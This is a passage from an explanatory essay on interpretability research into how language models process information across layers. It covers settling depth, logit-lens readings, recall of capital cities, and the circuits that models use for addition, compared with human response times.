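Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among 48 attempts at each question. They kept the half with the highest ratios in the first 50 tokens and took a majority vote among them. On one set of competition problems, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 92.7 per cent for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. Fifty tokens are too few to contain much of the solution to such a problem, so the ratio may reflect a promising way of starting as well as effort.

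If settling depth measured steps of computation, it should increase with the number of steps a problem needs. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for such an increase by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much this changed the calculations in later layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely affected the processing of later tokens. They concluded that these layers mostly adjust the probabilities of the next token. The average depth of the layers that mattered did not increase with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine, though they used only 20 examples at each level.

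Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking tokens all settle in the second half of the network, so late settling might reflect small adjustments between close alternatives rather than extra steps. However, the two groups studied mostly different models.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. A program wrote short family stories, and the model had to combine two to ten relationships, such as "Michael has a son called John" and "John has a sister named Elizabeth". The answer was always a single token, such as "daughter". In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

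In another experiment, researchers changed one relationship in a story so that the model's prediction changed, then copied one hidden state from the original run into the run on the changed story. If this restored the original prediction, the copied state carried the information that mattered at that layer. The models generally used more layers to combine information from different words when the chain of relationships was longer. This pattern was clearer in models trained on the task.

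In the same experiments, the logit lens read the right answer from the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50 per cent of the time on chains of ten relationships, but the model's output was right only 10 per cent of the time. Its most probable token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model was predicting a different question format.

Settling depth can also vary when the task is pure recall. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked models for the capitals of countries and American states. The capital of Illinois, for example, is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known. Models generally took more layers to settle on the right city when the wrong one was a strong competitor. A medium-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, tended to rank the wrong city higher in its middle layers and the right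 one higher at the end. Across several tasks, adding these layer-by-layer measures to the model's final probabilities improved predictions of human accuracy and response times.

Neither the people nor the models had to calculate a capital city, so a greater settling depth can come from competition between stored facts, which is how Campbell explains slow answers to simple sums. Other internal measures of time have the same problem. Mamba, a language model of a different design, assigns a duration to its processing of each word. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) found in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* that these durations help predict how long people take to read the word. This match does not show what the model or the person is doing during that time.

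### How language models add

Psychologists have had to infer how people do simple sums mainly from response times, and they still disagree about fast counting. Researchers can look inside a language model for the parts that produce the answer. So far they have found several mechanisms, none of which resembles counting or searching a table of complete sums.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that models add by combining many simple rules. Individual units in the network respond to patterns, such as a result that is a multiple of five, and raise the probability of matching answers. For 47 + 25, one rule might favour even numbers, another numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by five, and a third numbers between 65 and 75. Only 72 satisfies all three. This method may fail on sums that the rules do not cover well.

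Later studies found more organised processes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarises work showing two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the result and one that finds its last digit. If the first path narrows 47 + 25 to the ten numbers from 68 to 77, and the second finds that the answer ends in 2, only 72 is left. The network does not need a separate step to carry the 1. In the written traces that Hu and Wang studied, by contrast, sums with a carry took more tokens.

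*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes another process, in which the network represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by rotation. On a dial with ten positions, for example, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. Adding 7 and 5 means turning 252 degrees and then 180, for a total of 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. That leaves the dial at position 2, the last digit of 12. Rotating by 9 is a single operation, just like rotating by 2, so this process need not take longer for larger numbers.

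*Modular Arithmetic* reports separate circuits for separate digit positions, such as the units and the tens. Altering the activity of these circuits confirmed that they contribute to the corresponding digits, so this evidence does not depend only on what a probe can read. The various accounts may describe different parts of one process, or different models may add in different ways. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* treats rotation-like features as only a partial explanation, and *Modular Arithmetic* says there is still no unified one.

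None of these processes retrieves a whole answer, because the network combines partial results, and the same parts contribute to many different sums. Some parts may still be retrieved. There are only 100 pairs of single digits, so a network could easily store the last digit of each sum. The process as a whole is closer to computation, but response times don't reveal this, because the partial results form in parallel within a fixed number of layers, and their number need not grow with the size of the numbers being added. A model that adds two-digit numbers this way will use about the same time and number of tokens on every sum, just as a person who knows the answers by heart takes about the same time on each.
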